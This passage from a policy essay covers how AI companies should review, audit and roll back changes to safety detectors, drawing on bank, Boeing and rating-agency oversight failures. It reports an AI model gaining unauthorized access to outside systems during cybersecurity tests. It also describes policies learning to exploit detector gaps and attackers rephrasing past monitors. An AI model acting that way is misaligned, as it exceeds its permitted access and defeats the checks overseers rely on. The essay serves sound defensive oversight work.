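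The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, found both tests in common use when it reviewed local banks for *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). It praised one bank where a committee of business staff and specialists in money laundering, technology and operations approved changes to the system and recorded its reasons. For a safety detector, the shipping team should have a similar chance to argue its case, but the risk officer should make the decision.

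Below-the-line testing can produce alarming results. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, describes such tests at U.S. Bank. In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that about half of the transactions they had sampled over the past year from just below the alert limits had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank stopped the tests five months later and kept the limits.

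An AI company needs to test two groups of cases before approving the change. Reviewing the cases the change would stop flagging shows how many additional violations the detector would miss. Reviewing cases that score just below the current threshold shows how many it already misses.

### How many cases to read

Suppose a proposed change would remove about 8,000 flags per million outputs, and a share p of those flags are real violations. The chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no violation is

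(1 − p)ⁿ

If reviewers find no violations, p is probably below a bound set by the sample size. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for p gives a bound of about 3/n, or 1% for 300 cases. If p were above 1%, a sample of 300 would contain at least one violation more than 95% of the time. One percent of 8,000 is 80, so the change adds at most about 80 missed violations per million, with 95% confidence.

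The same method gives limits when reviewers do find violations.

| Violations found | Upper limit from 300 cases | Upper limit from 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0%, or 80 per million outputs | 0.10%, or 8 per million |
| 1 | 1.6%, or 126 per million | 0.16%, or 13 per million |
| 3 | 2.6%, or 205 per million | 0.26%, or 21 per million |

Whether 80 per million is low enough depends on the harm. The detector in the example already misses 200 violations per million, so 80 more would be a 40% increase. A company might accept that for insults but not for help with pathogens, where it would want the larger sample.

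Reviewers would have caught the relabeling in the example even with the smaller sample. Real violations made up 533 of the 8,513 newly unflagged cases, or 6.3%, so a sample of 300 should contain about 19. The chance of finding none is about four in a billion. If reviewers found 19, they could estimate that the change would add between 350 and 820 missed violations per million, far too many for a detector that was missing 200.

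A manager who reads only 40 cases has about an 8% chance of seeing no violations. A manager who sees two or three may attribute them to ordinary reviewer error.

An overall sample can also miss a small but dangerous group. Suppose 40 of the 8,000 cases concern pathogens. A sample of 300 would include one or two of them on average, with a 22% chance of including none. The company should sort the newly unflagged cases by subject, read all 40 pathogen cases and sample from the larger groups. HKMA saw a related problem in banks that grouped their customers badly before setting thresholds. Those banks' systems raised more false alerts and could leave higher-risk activity unmonitored.

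Reviewers make mistakes, so they rarely report zero even when the true number is zero. The panel described earlier, where each reviewer has a 10% error rate, would wrongly uphold about 2.8% of harmless cases, or 8 in a sample of 300. In the relabeling example it would uphold about 26, so the approver could still tell a good change from a bad one. But the panel could not verify a limit of 0.1%, because it would wrongly uphold about 84 of 3,000 harmless cases. A second blind panel can recheck every case the first one upholds, provided the company adopted that rule before the review began. Otherwise, the recheck is a retest that can only help the people who want the change.

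### When a clean sample is misleading

The calculation allows only for sampling error and assumes that the labels are right, which is why the shipping team can't label the sample. In the example, the narrower rules made violations of kind X look harmless. If the shipping team applies the same reading to the sample, it will mark all 19 violations harmless and report a rate below 1%, although the true rate is 6.3%.

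Reading more cases makes this worse. With 3,000 cases, the same people would miss about 188 violations and report a rate below 0.1%, which would look ten times as precise but be no more accurate.

Independent reviewers would make the same mistake if the company gave them only the new rules, because X is harmless under those rules. They should judge each case under the old rules as well. Before signing, the risk officer should read some of the cases that are violations under the old rules but harmless under the new ones, because the rule change caused that difference. If they are all students' questions about toxins, the new rule works as intended. If some give a missing detail to a person who already has the rest of a method, the officer has found X before it reached any user.

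Even correct labels describe only the traffic that was sampled, and that traffic can change once the company trains the policy against the new detector. If a violation that slipped through 8 times per million grew as much as X did in the example, from 667 to 5,000, it would slip through 60 times per million. It may not grow at all, since policies don't find every gap. But the company can't predict from the original sample whether it will grow, and the sample doesn't account for users who hear about the gap and start to exploit it.

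The approval should therefore name the policy that the reviewers tested and expire when the company retrains that policy. The banks that HKMA examined reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also reviewed them after a surge in alerts or the launch of a new product. An AI company retrains its policies more often than that, so a fixed schedule alone would leave long gaps between a retraining and the next review.

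### Limited release and going back

A limited release can provide the larger sample. Suppose the assistant produces a million outputs a day and the new detector replaces the old one on 5% of them for a week. Those 350,000 outputs will include about 3,000 that the old detector flags and the new one doesn't. Blind reviewers can read these as they arrive. The company should also confirm that the version now running is the one the risk officer approved. The HKMA did this for banks by rebuilding their detection rules from the written specifications and comparing the resulting alerts with those from the live systems. It found that most of the rules worked as intended.

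For the worst harms, even a rollout to 5% of traffic can be too risky, because any user, including an attacker, could be in that 5%. The company can start with users whose identity it has checked, or let the new detector score outputs silently while the old one still blocks violations. A silent trial doesn't show how attackers would respond to the new detector, but it exposes nobody to violations that only the new detector misses.

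Going back to the old detector is simple only while the new one is used just to block outputs. If the company has also used the new detector as a penalty in training, restoring the old one doesn't remove what the policy learned from that training. In the example, the old detector would again catch about 90% of the 5,000 X outputs, but the other 500 would get through, compared with 67 before the change. The company should therefore use the new detector only to block outputs during the trial period, and should save a copy of the policy before using the detector in training.

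Reverting to the old detector should be as automatic as possible, because three weeks after a successful launch, nobody will want to be responsible for bringing back 8,000 false positives per million. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs call for runs to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. Similarly, if nobody has reviewed the week's sample by its deadline, the old detector could take over again until somebody does.

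### Is the delay worth it?

If two reviewers spend five minutes each on a case, 300 cases take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours, which is about a week's work for a dozen people. With the attack tests and the limited release, a full review might take three weeks. A complete safety argument takes longer. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on the outside review of Google DeepMind's argument.

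The delay harms users. In the version of the example where reviewers made no mistakes, the new detector wrongly flagged 7,980 fewer outputs per million. At a million outputs a day, a three-week review would lead to about 168,000 wrong flags that the company could have prevented. Many of them would leave a nurse or a student without an answer.

A bad change also does harm. The relabeling under pressure added 533 missed violations per million. If nobody noticed for six months, about 96,000 more violations would get through, even if the policy never adapted. The review is worth doing if bad changes are common enough, and how common they need to be depends on how serious a missed violation is.

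| A missed violation counts as | Cost of a bad change over six months, in false positives | A three-week review pays off if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false positive | 96,000 | Never |
| 50 false positives | 4.8 million | More than 1 proposal in 29 is bad |
| 500 false positives | 48 million | More than 1 proposal in 286 is bad |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the review catches every bad change. It still shows that one procedure shouldn't apply to every detector. Nobody knows how often proposals contain a hidden mistake of this size, but one in 286 seems a low threshold for a detector that guards against pathogens. For a detector of rude jokes, the full review would do more harm than good. A comparison on the same traffic and a sample of 300, both finished within two or three days, would be enough. The 2026 bank guidance likewise lets banks match the rigor of their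 checks to the risk a model poses.

A company can also use its review time more efficiently. The detector team can combine a month's repairs into one release, as long as the reviewers can tell which repair removed which flags. It can also release clear improvements first and hold doubtful ones for longer review. If the company exempts school biology this week and leaves toxin storage for the full review, the student with a question about giraffes doesn't have to wait for the decision on toxin storage.

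### Urgent fixes

Some problems can't wait three weeks, such as a faulty update that makes the detector block every question about medicine doses when hospitals use the assistant. The fastest remedy is to restore the previous detector, which has already passed review. This needs no new signature unless the update was meant to close a known bypass, which restoring the old detector would reopen.

If the company has no earlier version to restore, it needs an emergency process for approving a fix. The 2026 bank guidance accepts that a bank may have to use a model before validation is complete because of an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI company could let the risk officer, or a deputy on call, approve a temporary fix within hours. The fix would cover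 only the affected subject and lapse after a week unless it passed the full review.

The company should explicitly exclude launch dates from what counts as an urgent business need. A launch date would easily pass for one, but the company chose the date and can move it. To discourage abuse, the company can report every emergency approval to the board committee, along with the name of the person who asked for it.

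### Changes that only tighten the boundary

A lighter procedure is easier to justify when a change makes the detector stricter. If attackers are sharing a new bypass, each day of review lets more of them through, while the worst result of acting too fast is usually that some users are irritated and get their answers later. The head of the detector team could reasonably approve such a change alone and tell the risk officer the same day.

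The company first has to establish that the change only tightens the boundary. Lowering the threshold of the same detector qualifies, because every output it flagged before will still score above the new threshold. So does adding a second detector and blocking whatever either one flags. Retraining doesn't automatically qualify, even if the flag rate rises, because a detector that has learned to recognize a new bypass may have become worse at something else. The company can check by running both versions on the same traffic, which takes hours rather than weeks. If the new version doesn't flag something the old one did, the change should go back to the full procedure.

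Tightening a detector too quickly can also cause damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites two accidents as examples of the harm a single approved change can do. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. A faulty detector can cut off an assistant that a hospital relies on, so even an urgent tightening should reach a small share of users first, if only for an hour.

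If one person can tighten the detector in a day but loosening it takes three weeks, the detector will tend to become stricter over months, even if nobody intends it. Its owners already lean toward strictness. Each quick tightening should therefore expire after about 30 days unless the company has measured its false positives and found them within the cap for that subject. When a tightening expires, the detector returns to its earlier approved setting without a new signature.

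## Checking past relabels for signs of pressure

A year of changes to a detector can greatly loosen its boundary even if each change passes review. If each of 12 monthly versions catches 3% fewer violations than the one before, the last catches 31% fewer than the original. An auditor who can read a whole year of relabels is more likely to notice this drift. Under the division of duties described earlier, internal audit, which reports to the board, does this job.

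### What the log has to contain

For every disputed flag, the auditor needs:

- the full exchange and the kind of violation at issue
- the old and new labels, with the reviewers' votes and reasons
- who asked for the change, when they asked and when reviewers decided
- the detector's score, and the versions of the detector, the policy and the labeling rules
- whether the label later went into training data or a test set

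The log must include disputes that failed, because otherwise nobody can calculate how often disputes succeed. The auditor also needs the launch dates that were planned at the time, since pressure builds before a planned date even if the launch is later delayed. Nobody should be able to edit a log entry. People can still relabel a case without logging it, so the auditor should compare successive versions of the training data. If 10,900 labels changed and the log has 10,520 relabels, someone has to explain the other 380.

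The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody could later find harmful content in those chats without going back to the raw transcripts, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen attack tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Checking some of the attack tests was good practice, though 30 clean transcripts only rule out a rate above about 10%. A rescan like this can recover what an exchange contained but not who wanted a label changed.

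A search can also skip part of the record without anyone noticing. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as severe.

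An auditor of relabels should start with a list of every place the company stores labels. The terms Anthropic gave METR would also suit an outside auditor. Those terms let METR see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information with it.

### What the counts can show

The simplest figure is the ratio of flags removed to flags added. In the worked example, reviewers removed 9,980 flags when they were honest and 10,520 under pressure, and added none either time. An auditor can therefore tell from a lopsided ratio that nobody is checking unflagged outputs, but not why reviewers removed flags. An even ratio would be an unreasonable target, because if the reviewers had also read 11,780 random unflagged outputs, the same as the number of flags they read, they would have found only two or three missed violations. The trend in removals is more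 useful. Reviewers should have fewer false positives to remove as the detector improves, so the auditor should look more closely if the number of removals holds steady. A team can improve the ratio by adding flags to trivial cases, so the auditor should count severe harms separately.

The auditor should also compare how often each group's disputes succeed. Suppose reviewers grant 45% of the shipping team's disputes and 25% of users'. The team may pick stronger cases because it knows the rules, so the auditor should compare similar cases. If the gap persists, it suggests that reviewers can guess who raised a dispute even though they aren't told. The shipping team could also disguise its requests by having customer support file them, so the log should record where each dispute began.

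Reviewers are easier to compare if the case manager assigns cases at random. If one reviewer then clears 60% of cases and the others clear 30%, the difference can't be due to the mix of cases, although that reviewer may be lenient for reasons unrelated to the launch.

Another sign of pressure is a cluster of relabels on one behavior that has recently become more common in the policy's outputs. In the worked example, the cluster doesn't show up in X's share of relabels. All 540 wrong clearances concerned violations of kind X, but X made up 5.1% of both flags and relabels. Reviewers cleared 90% of X flags, close to the 89% they cleared overall. The auditor therefore has to compare the clearance rate for X with its past rate. If reviewers used to clear 5% of X flags and now clear 90%, either the rules or the reviewers have changed. Someone can hide even this change by filing X under several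 headings, so the auditor should sort the cases again from their text.

If X became more common after the relabeling, the policy may have learned that X no longer brings a penalty. If it became more common before, the shipping team had a motive to relabel it, since that takes less work than retraining the policy to avoid X. But a new group of customers who ask for X would also lead to more X, more complaints and more relabels.

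### The timing test

Suppose the auditor counts the four weeks before each planned launch as launch weeks. Reviewers removed 300 of 1,000 disputed flags in launch weeks and 200 of 1,000 in other weeks. Overall they removed 500 of 2,000, so p = 0.25, and the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 0.019

The difference of 0.10 is about five standard errors. If launches had no effect and each decision were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

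Decisions often aren't independent, though. Reviewers might use one argument about textbook information to settle 20 similar flags. If all the flags came in batches of 20 that reviewers decided the same way, the auditor would have 50 independent decisions in each group instead of 1,000. The standard error would be about 4.5 times larger, and the difference would be only 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The auditor should therefore group near-identical cases before running the test. The auditor must also fix the length of the launch window in advance, because someone who tries several windows can pick whichever gives the most dramatic result.

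Even a solid difference can have an innocent cause. Before a launch, the shipping team tries the product on many ordinary questions and so runs into more obvious false positives. In this version of the numbers, reviewers are exactly as strict in launch weeks as at other times:

| Kind of disputed flag | Removed in launch weeks | Removed in other weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science and medicine | 250 of 500 (50%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |
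| Everything else | 50 of 500 (10%) | 75 of 750 (10%) |
| Total | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The auditor can check for this by comparing the rates within each subject, but cases can also differ in ways that no category captures. A blind re-review avoids that problem. New reviewers read all 500 removed flags, mixed with flags that the original reviewers upheld, without knowing which week any case came from. They apply the rules in force before the relabeling, so that nobody can use a convenient rule change to justify the relabels.

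If only the mix changed, the new reviewers should overturn about the same share of removals from both periods, perhaps 30 of 300 from launch weeks and 20 of 200 from the other period. If the extra 100 removals in launch weeks were all mistakes, the reviewers would overturn about 120 of the 300 and still 20 of the 200, a difference of about seven standard errors. The difference between the periods is more informative than either share, because honest reviewers overturn many decisions wherever the rules are vague.

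Re-reviewing the upheld flags helps test two explanations other than launch pressure. Reviewers may be too strict in ordinary weeks and accurate before launches, when the shipping team explains its cases properly. If so, the new reviewers would clear many of the flags upheld in ordinary weeks. Alternatively, a backlog may have made the original reviewers careless. In that case they probably also upheld more flags on harmless replies by mistake, whereas launch pressure would push the errors mostly toward "harmless".

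The auditor still has to read messages and talk to people to establish whether anyone pressured a reviewer. The company should restore the wrongly changed labels whatever the cause. A team that knows the window is four weeks can evade the test by filing its disputes in the fifth, and a company that launches something every month has no ordinary weeks to compare.

### Running the old detector silently

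The log only covers cases that someone disputed. To find out what a new detector lets through, a company can keep the old one running silently after the limited release ends. Software engineers call this a shadow deployment. Microsoft describes it as a way of "sanity checking" a model before it goes live, and DataRobot's *Challengers*, the manual for a commercial tool, describes continuing the comparison after launch. That tool requires customers to store their predictions, so a company has to start storing them before it needs them.

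The old detector is worse in many ways, so it will often disagree with the new one, and the auditor should watch how the disagreement changes. In the worked example, the old detector at first flags 8,513 outputs per million that the new one doesn't, mostly false positives. After the policy adapts and X becomes more common, that number rises to 11,980, while the new detector's flag rate rises only from 0.33% to 0.37%. The change is much easier to see when the auditor sorts the disagreements by kind, because those involving X rise from 533 to 4,000.

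When each of the 12 monthly versions loses 3%, a comparison with last month's version never shows more than a 3% loss, so the company should also keep one older version running, such as the last one the auditors examined in full. Scoring a random 5% of outputs would keep the cost down and still find about 27 of the 533 X disagreements per million outputs.

An old detector becomes less useful with time. It can't reveal harm it was never able to detect, and a policy trained against it for months may have learned to produce that kind of harm. It may also be unable to process new kinds of output, such as long sequences of actions on a computer. Budget cuts are probably the most likely reason for the check to end, since users wouldn't notice if a detector that blocks nothing were switched off. Only the auditors should be able to switch off the old detector.

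### Keeping the frozen test set useful

Live traffic changes from week to week, so the auditors also need to run every detector on the frozen test set to compare versions years apart. But the set gradually stops resembling the policy's outputs. For example, a set collected before the WildGuard experiment would contain few replies that open with a refusal and then comply, so a detector could score well on it and still miss most such replies in use.

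The auditors can add a dated block of recent cases every few months and report each block separately. They should leave the older blocks alone, because replacing old cases would lose the comparison over time. If a detector catches 90% of the violations in January's block and 60% in October's, the violations have changed and January's score no longer describes current traffic. The new cases should come from several places, such as outside attackers, user reports and outputs that only one detector flagged, because a block made up of the live detector's own flags would give that detector a perfect score.

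Engineers can also overfit to a test set they never see, by submitting many versions of a detector and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose the set has 300 cases of X, and the detector team submits 20 versions that each truly catch 90% of X. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 93%. The team picks that version and reports a three-point improvement that doesn't exist. The auditors can limit the number of submissions, or keep a second test set and use it only on the version the team chooses.

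If cases leak into the training data, the detector's scores rise because it has memorized the answers. The auditors can test for a leak by rewording some cases without changing their meaning. A detector that catches 95% of the originals and 75% of the reworded ones has probably trained on the originals. The auditors should then retire that block of cases.

### A second detector built from different labels

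The old detector and the new one share most of their labels, so they share many mistakes. A second detector helps more if its labels come from people the shipping team can't influence. Anthropic's nuclear weapons classifier partly meets this condition. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of the US nuclear arsenal, spent a year testing Claude and drew up a list of indicators of worrying conversations. Anthropic used the list to train and test the classifier, reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests, and deployed it on real conversations. A product manager can't rewrite the agency's indicators, but Anthropic still runs the software.

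Auditors can also use a second detector to estimate how many violations the live detector misses. Suppose the second detector flags 1,500 outputs that blind reviewers confirm as violations, and the live detector flagged 950 of them. The live detector then catches about 63% of violations, as long as the two make unrelated mistakes. If both miss the same disguised requests, those violations are not among the 1,500 and the 63% estimate is too high. Jev and Llama Guard 3 shared far more mistakes than chance would produce, so auditors should treat a catch rate estimated this way as an upper bound.

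The check loses its value if the company retrains the second detector on the first one's corrected labels to make the two agree. This would look like routine maintenance, but it would remove the disagreements that the check relies on.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

Claude rates the safety of each conversation itself, which Anthropic calls self-assessment. This is a published example of a second signal finding misuse that other methods missed. Along with the rating, Claude names the kind of harm, assigns a priority for human review and explains its judgment in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the method's catch rate on Fable 5 was 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations, with a false positive rate of 1% in both cases.

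Further details come from 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese press account. The method found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It adds less than 2% to the cost of running the model, because Claude has already processed the conversation. The share of violations caught rose with model size, from about 16% to 96% across four sizes. When the researchers removed all fraud examples from the training data, Claude still caught at least 80% of fraud, so the method may catch kinds of harm that nobody has labeled yet. This is valuable when auditing relabels, because the labels themselves are in doubt.

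Self-assessment did poorly as a live filter. It cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a block can rephrase and try again. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background and groups the results by customer every night.

Claude's self-assessment has serious limits as a check on Anthropic's own decisions. Claude learned to make these assessments from a stronger Claude model that applied Anthropic's safety rules, and 凤凰网 notes that it inherits that model's blind spots. If Anthropic narrowed a rule and retrained both the classifier and the self-assessment on it, both would stop flagging the cases the rule no longer covered. An administrator can also exempt approved security work by adding a line to the instruction, so auditors need a log of those exemptions too.

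O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that persuades Claude to give a harmful answer may also affect its judgment of that answer. A small separate classifier understands less, but the attacker hasn't been trying to manipulate it. Self-assessment also makes duties harder to separate, because the policy is its own detector and whoever retrains it changes both, perhaps without meaning to.

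Outsiders can't easily test any of this. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post by researchers without access to the leading companies' monitoring systems, calls for much more thorough study of those systems' robustness. Auditors inside the company could have an older, unchanged model assess a random sample of the same conversations. It would have to read each one from the beginning, losing most of the compute savings, but the shipping team couldn't alter its judgment by training the next policy.

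## How well independent reviewers have resisted commercial pressure

Banks, aircraft makers and credit rating agencies had formally independent reviewers long before AI companies had safety detectors. Investigators have described in detail how some of those reviewers gave in, or lost the argument, when refusing would have cost money. Statistical studies give less detail about individual cases, but they also cover reviewers who resisted the pressure.

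### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on bets about whether companies would default on their debts. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

The bank limited each unit's value at risk, an estimate of the loss that the unit should exceed on only one day in 20. The limit for this unit was $95 million. In January the unit's bets pushed both it and the whole bank over their limits, and chief executive Jamie Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit. The unit was finishing a new model for calculating value at risk, and an employee predicted in an internal email that it would cut the unit's figure by 44%. The bank approved the model at the end of the month, and the figure dropped overnight from $132 million to $66 million.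 This put the unit back under its limit without any reduction in its bets, and its traders then made them much larger.

JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which sat outside the trading unit, was supposed to be the safeguard. The bank's own inquiry, published in January 2013, found that the group had come under pressure to finish quickly and may have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result. The reviewers knew that staff were copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, but approved the model on a promise to automate the work. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result and made the bets look less volatile than they were. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and corrected the unit's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

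The unit had a reasonable argument for the change. Its staff thought the old model exaggerated the risk, and they had started work on a new one before the January breach. If a reviewer had asked about their motives, they would probably have answered sincerely. Comparing the new model's estimates with the portfolio's actual gains and losses would have been more useful, but the group settled for a limited test of that kind.

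Other warnings also failed because nobody with the power to shrink the bets acted on them in time. The unit breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. A separate measure put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, and a senior risk manager in the unit dismissed the figure as "garbage". The bank's regulator received reports of the breaches and did not follow them up.

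### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank set its limits on money-laundering alerts to suit its staffing. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in its *Complaint* (2018) that the bank fixed the number of alerts in advance instead of choosing a risk score above which every case would raise one. A customer with a high score could escape review because enough others had scored higher that month.

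The software's vendor had originally recommended a fixed number of alerts. But the bank cut its main monthly quota from 1,500 alerts in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. In 2012, with over $340 billion in assets, it employed 32 investigators. Another rule blocked some new alerts on any account that had raised one in the past 90 days, whatever their score. A consultant later estimated that in 2013 this rule had kept the bank from investigating as many as 6,000 alerts that it should have investigated.

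The bank's own staff found the problem through the tests below the limits, which they ran from 2007 to April 2012. Official accounts of the results differ, though even the lowest figure is alarming. For the year to November 2011, FinCEN reported that about half of the sampled cases led to a suspicious activity report, while the complaint gives average rates of 30% to 80%. In the press release *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, prosecutors gave a range from just over 25% to 80% for the tests in general. These figures are compatible if some alert rules missed far more than others.

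None of these rates applies to everything the bank left unread, though, because staff sampled right next to the limits, where suspicious cases are most common. After the bank removed the caps and made other repairs, it reviewed several past six-month periods, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. Applying the 30% to 80% rates to all the unread cases would have greatly overestimated the number of missed reports, and it is easy to make the same mistake with a safety detector.

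Some employees asked for lower limits so they could investigate more cases. The bank ended the tests instead, and prosecutors called its internal explanation a pretext. In a 2009 memo, the officer who ran the program had already warned that a regulator could easily argue that the tests should lead to more alerts.

The bank had three safeguards on paper, and each one failed differently:

- **Validation.** The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found in 2010 that the person validating the software was not independent. The software's manager then wrote the validations himself and had a colleague read and sign them. He told the colleague that a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that "until we are forced to go there . . . you are sufficient".
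- **Senior management.** In 2013 employees prepared slides warning the chief executive about the alert caps. The compliance chief took out the references to the caps and added good news.
- **The regulator.** An OCC examiner repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to its staff. Employees were under instructions not to volunteer information, and one left resource limits out of a meeting's minutes for fear of the OCC's disapproval.

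The bank's parent company accepted prosecutors' statement of facts and agreed to a $528 million penalty. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. According to *FinCEN Penalizes Former Risk Executive for Bank Secrecy Act Violations* (Knutson and Kutler, 2020), he had also served as chief compliance officer and had reported to the bank's chief risk officer and chief executive. Reporting directly to top executives therefore doesn't guarantee that bad news will reach them. At an AI company, the engineers who test a detector need a way to reach the board without going through their team's head.

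### Boeing's delegated approvals

More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve much of the company's work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. They inspect parts, witness tests and approve designs. Boeing has to let them decide without interference, but it also pays and promotes them.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of these reviewers, 39% of respondents felt undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited the survey in its 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes had killed 346 people. In 2021 Reuters reported that 35% of a small sample of reviewers had told the FAA about problems such as pressure and obstacles to openness. These percentages don't measure how often pressure led to wrong approvals, since the 39% would include any reviewer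 who felt pressure but still refused to approve.

After the crashes, Boeing restructured the management of the reviewers, and Congress ordered an outside assessment. A panel with members from NASA, labor unions, industry and the FAA held more than 250 interviews and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

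The panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but not ended them. Boeing could still punish a reviewer through salary or through the ranking that determines who loses work first in a downturn. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. Supervisors who controlled an engineer's pay also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. When the panel asked for data on whether the reforms were working, Boeing provided none.

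The reviewers could not always count on the regulator to support them either. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the reviewers and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting them.

The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. A year later, the FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, while the panel was still working. In one case, a reviewer had found that a 737 MAX did not meet the applicable standards, and another employee pressed the reviewer to sign off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Part of the system worked, since the reviewer reached an independent judgment and the FAA found out about the pressure, but the proposed fines totaled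 a small fraction of the price of one airliner.

### Credit ratings above the agency's own model

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and bonds into securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices. Losses fell on the lower slices first, so the top slice could earn the highest rating, AAA. Sellers generally earned more when the AAA slice was larger, and they paid the agencies that rated it. The agencies published their standards and had committees approve ratings, which was supposed to keep sellers from influencing analysts' judgment.

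*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examines 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency and compares the AAA slice that the agency's main model allowed with the slice the agency approved. Analysts frequently made the slice larger than the model allowed, and the adjustments tended to be biggest where the model allowed least. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the grade below. Accounting for both the larger slices and the looser default standard, Griffin and Tang calculated that the average AAA slice had only as much protection against losses as a BBB rating required, several grades lower.

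Griffin and Tang found that factors that could justify departing from the model, such as the skill of the people managing the loans, explained little of the analysts' adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, the opposite of what one would expect if analysts had been adding useful knowledge. The study can't establish that analysts meant to please clients, because honest overconfidence during a housing boom could have produced a similar pattern, with the same result for investors.

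An AI company could run this test on its own reviewers by logging the detector's score with each relabel and later checking whether the cases they judged most leniently turned out worse than the others.

### Evidence that independence helps

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 large US banking companies. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. An experienced and active board risk committee also raised the score.

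Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares lost less on the worst trading days. They also had better profits and returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower risk in the next.

A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans for its own reasons, so the officer may not be what makes the bank safer. Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that low risk caused the high score, and comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in culture. Neither step rules out the possibility that a new chief executive changed both the risk officer's standing and the bank's willingness to take risks. The index also combines independence with pay and seniority, so the study can't show which of them matters. The study makes it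 plausible that independence reduces risk, but it doesn't measure by how much.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive had better stock returns and returns on equity during the crisis. Again, the reporting line may not have caused the better returns, because banks chose their own reporting lines.

Better evidence on cause comes from bank examiners. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered US banks, on a schedule set in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two groups rated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Their strictness seems to have been at least partly justified, because greater leniency by state examiners was associated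 with more bank failures.

Agarwal and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the weight state examiners gave to the local economy, and partly to their resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. Similarly, sympathy for the people a refusal would hurt may be enough to soften the judgment of detector owners who sit with the shipping team. Like the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, the study suggests that changing a reviewer's position changes what the reviewer reports.

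### Delays requested by OpenAI's safety committee

The clearest public example of overseers slowing down an AI company is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can require safety measures or halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also testified that its requests for information had delayed a model in practice on many other occasions, and that the committee met no pushback.

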